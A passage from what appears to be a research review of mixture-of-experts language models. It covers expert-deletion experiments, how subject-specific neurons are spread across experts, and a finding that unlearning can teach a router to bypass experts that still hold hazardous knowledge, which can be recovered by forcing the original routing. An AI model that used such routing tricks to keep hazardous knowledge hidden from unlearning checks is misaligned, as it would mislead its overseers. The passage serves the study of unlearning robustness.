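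Other experiments that deleted single experts had mixed results. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) deleted an expert that Qwen3-30B-A3B normally uses for words about religion. The probability of such words fell by only 0.09 percentage points more than when they deleted a comparable expert, a difference within the margin of error. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a much larger effect. On a prompt about a patient with a serious diagnosis, deleting one heavily weighted expert cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%.

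Experts may be the wrong unit for locating knowledge of a subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for neurons that contribute strongly to one kind of text, such as medicine or code, but not to others. Between 66% and 83% of these neurons were in experts with an unusually high concentration of them, and the rest were scattered across the others. Text on a subject tended to use the experts where that subject's neurons were concentrated, but the median correlation was only 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the model. Deleting the most heavily used experts would therefore miss some of a subject's neurons and remove neurons that serve other subjects.

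Light use can be misleading too. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, found that unlearning can train a router to avoid experts that still hold the hazardous knowledge. After unlearning, one model scored 26% on WMDP questions, but 37% when they forced it to use its original choice of experts.
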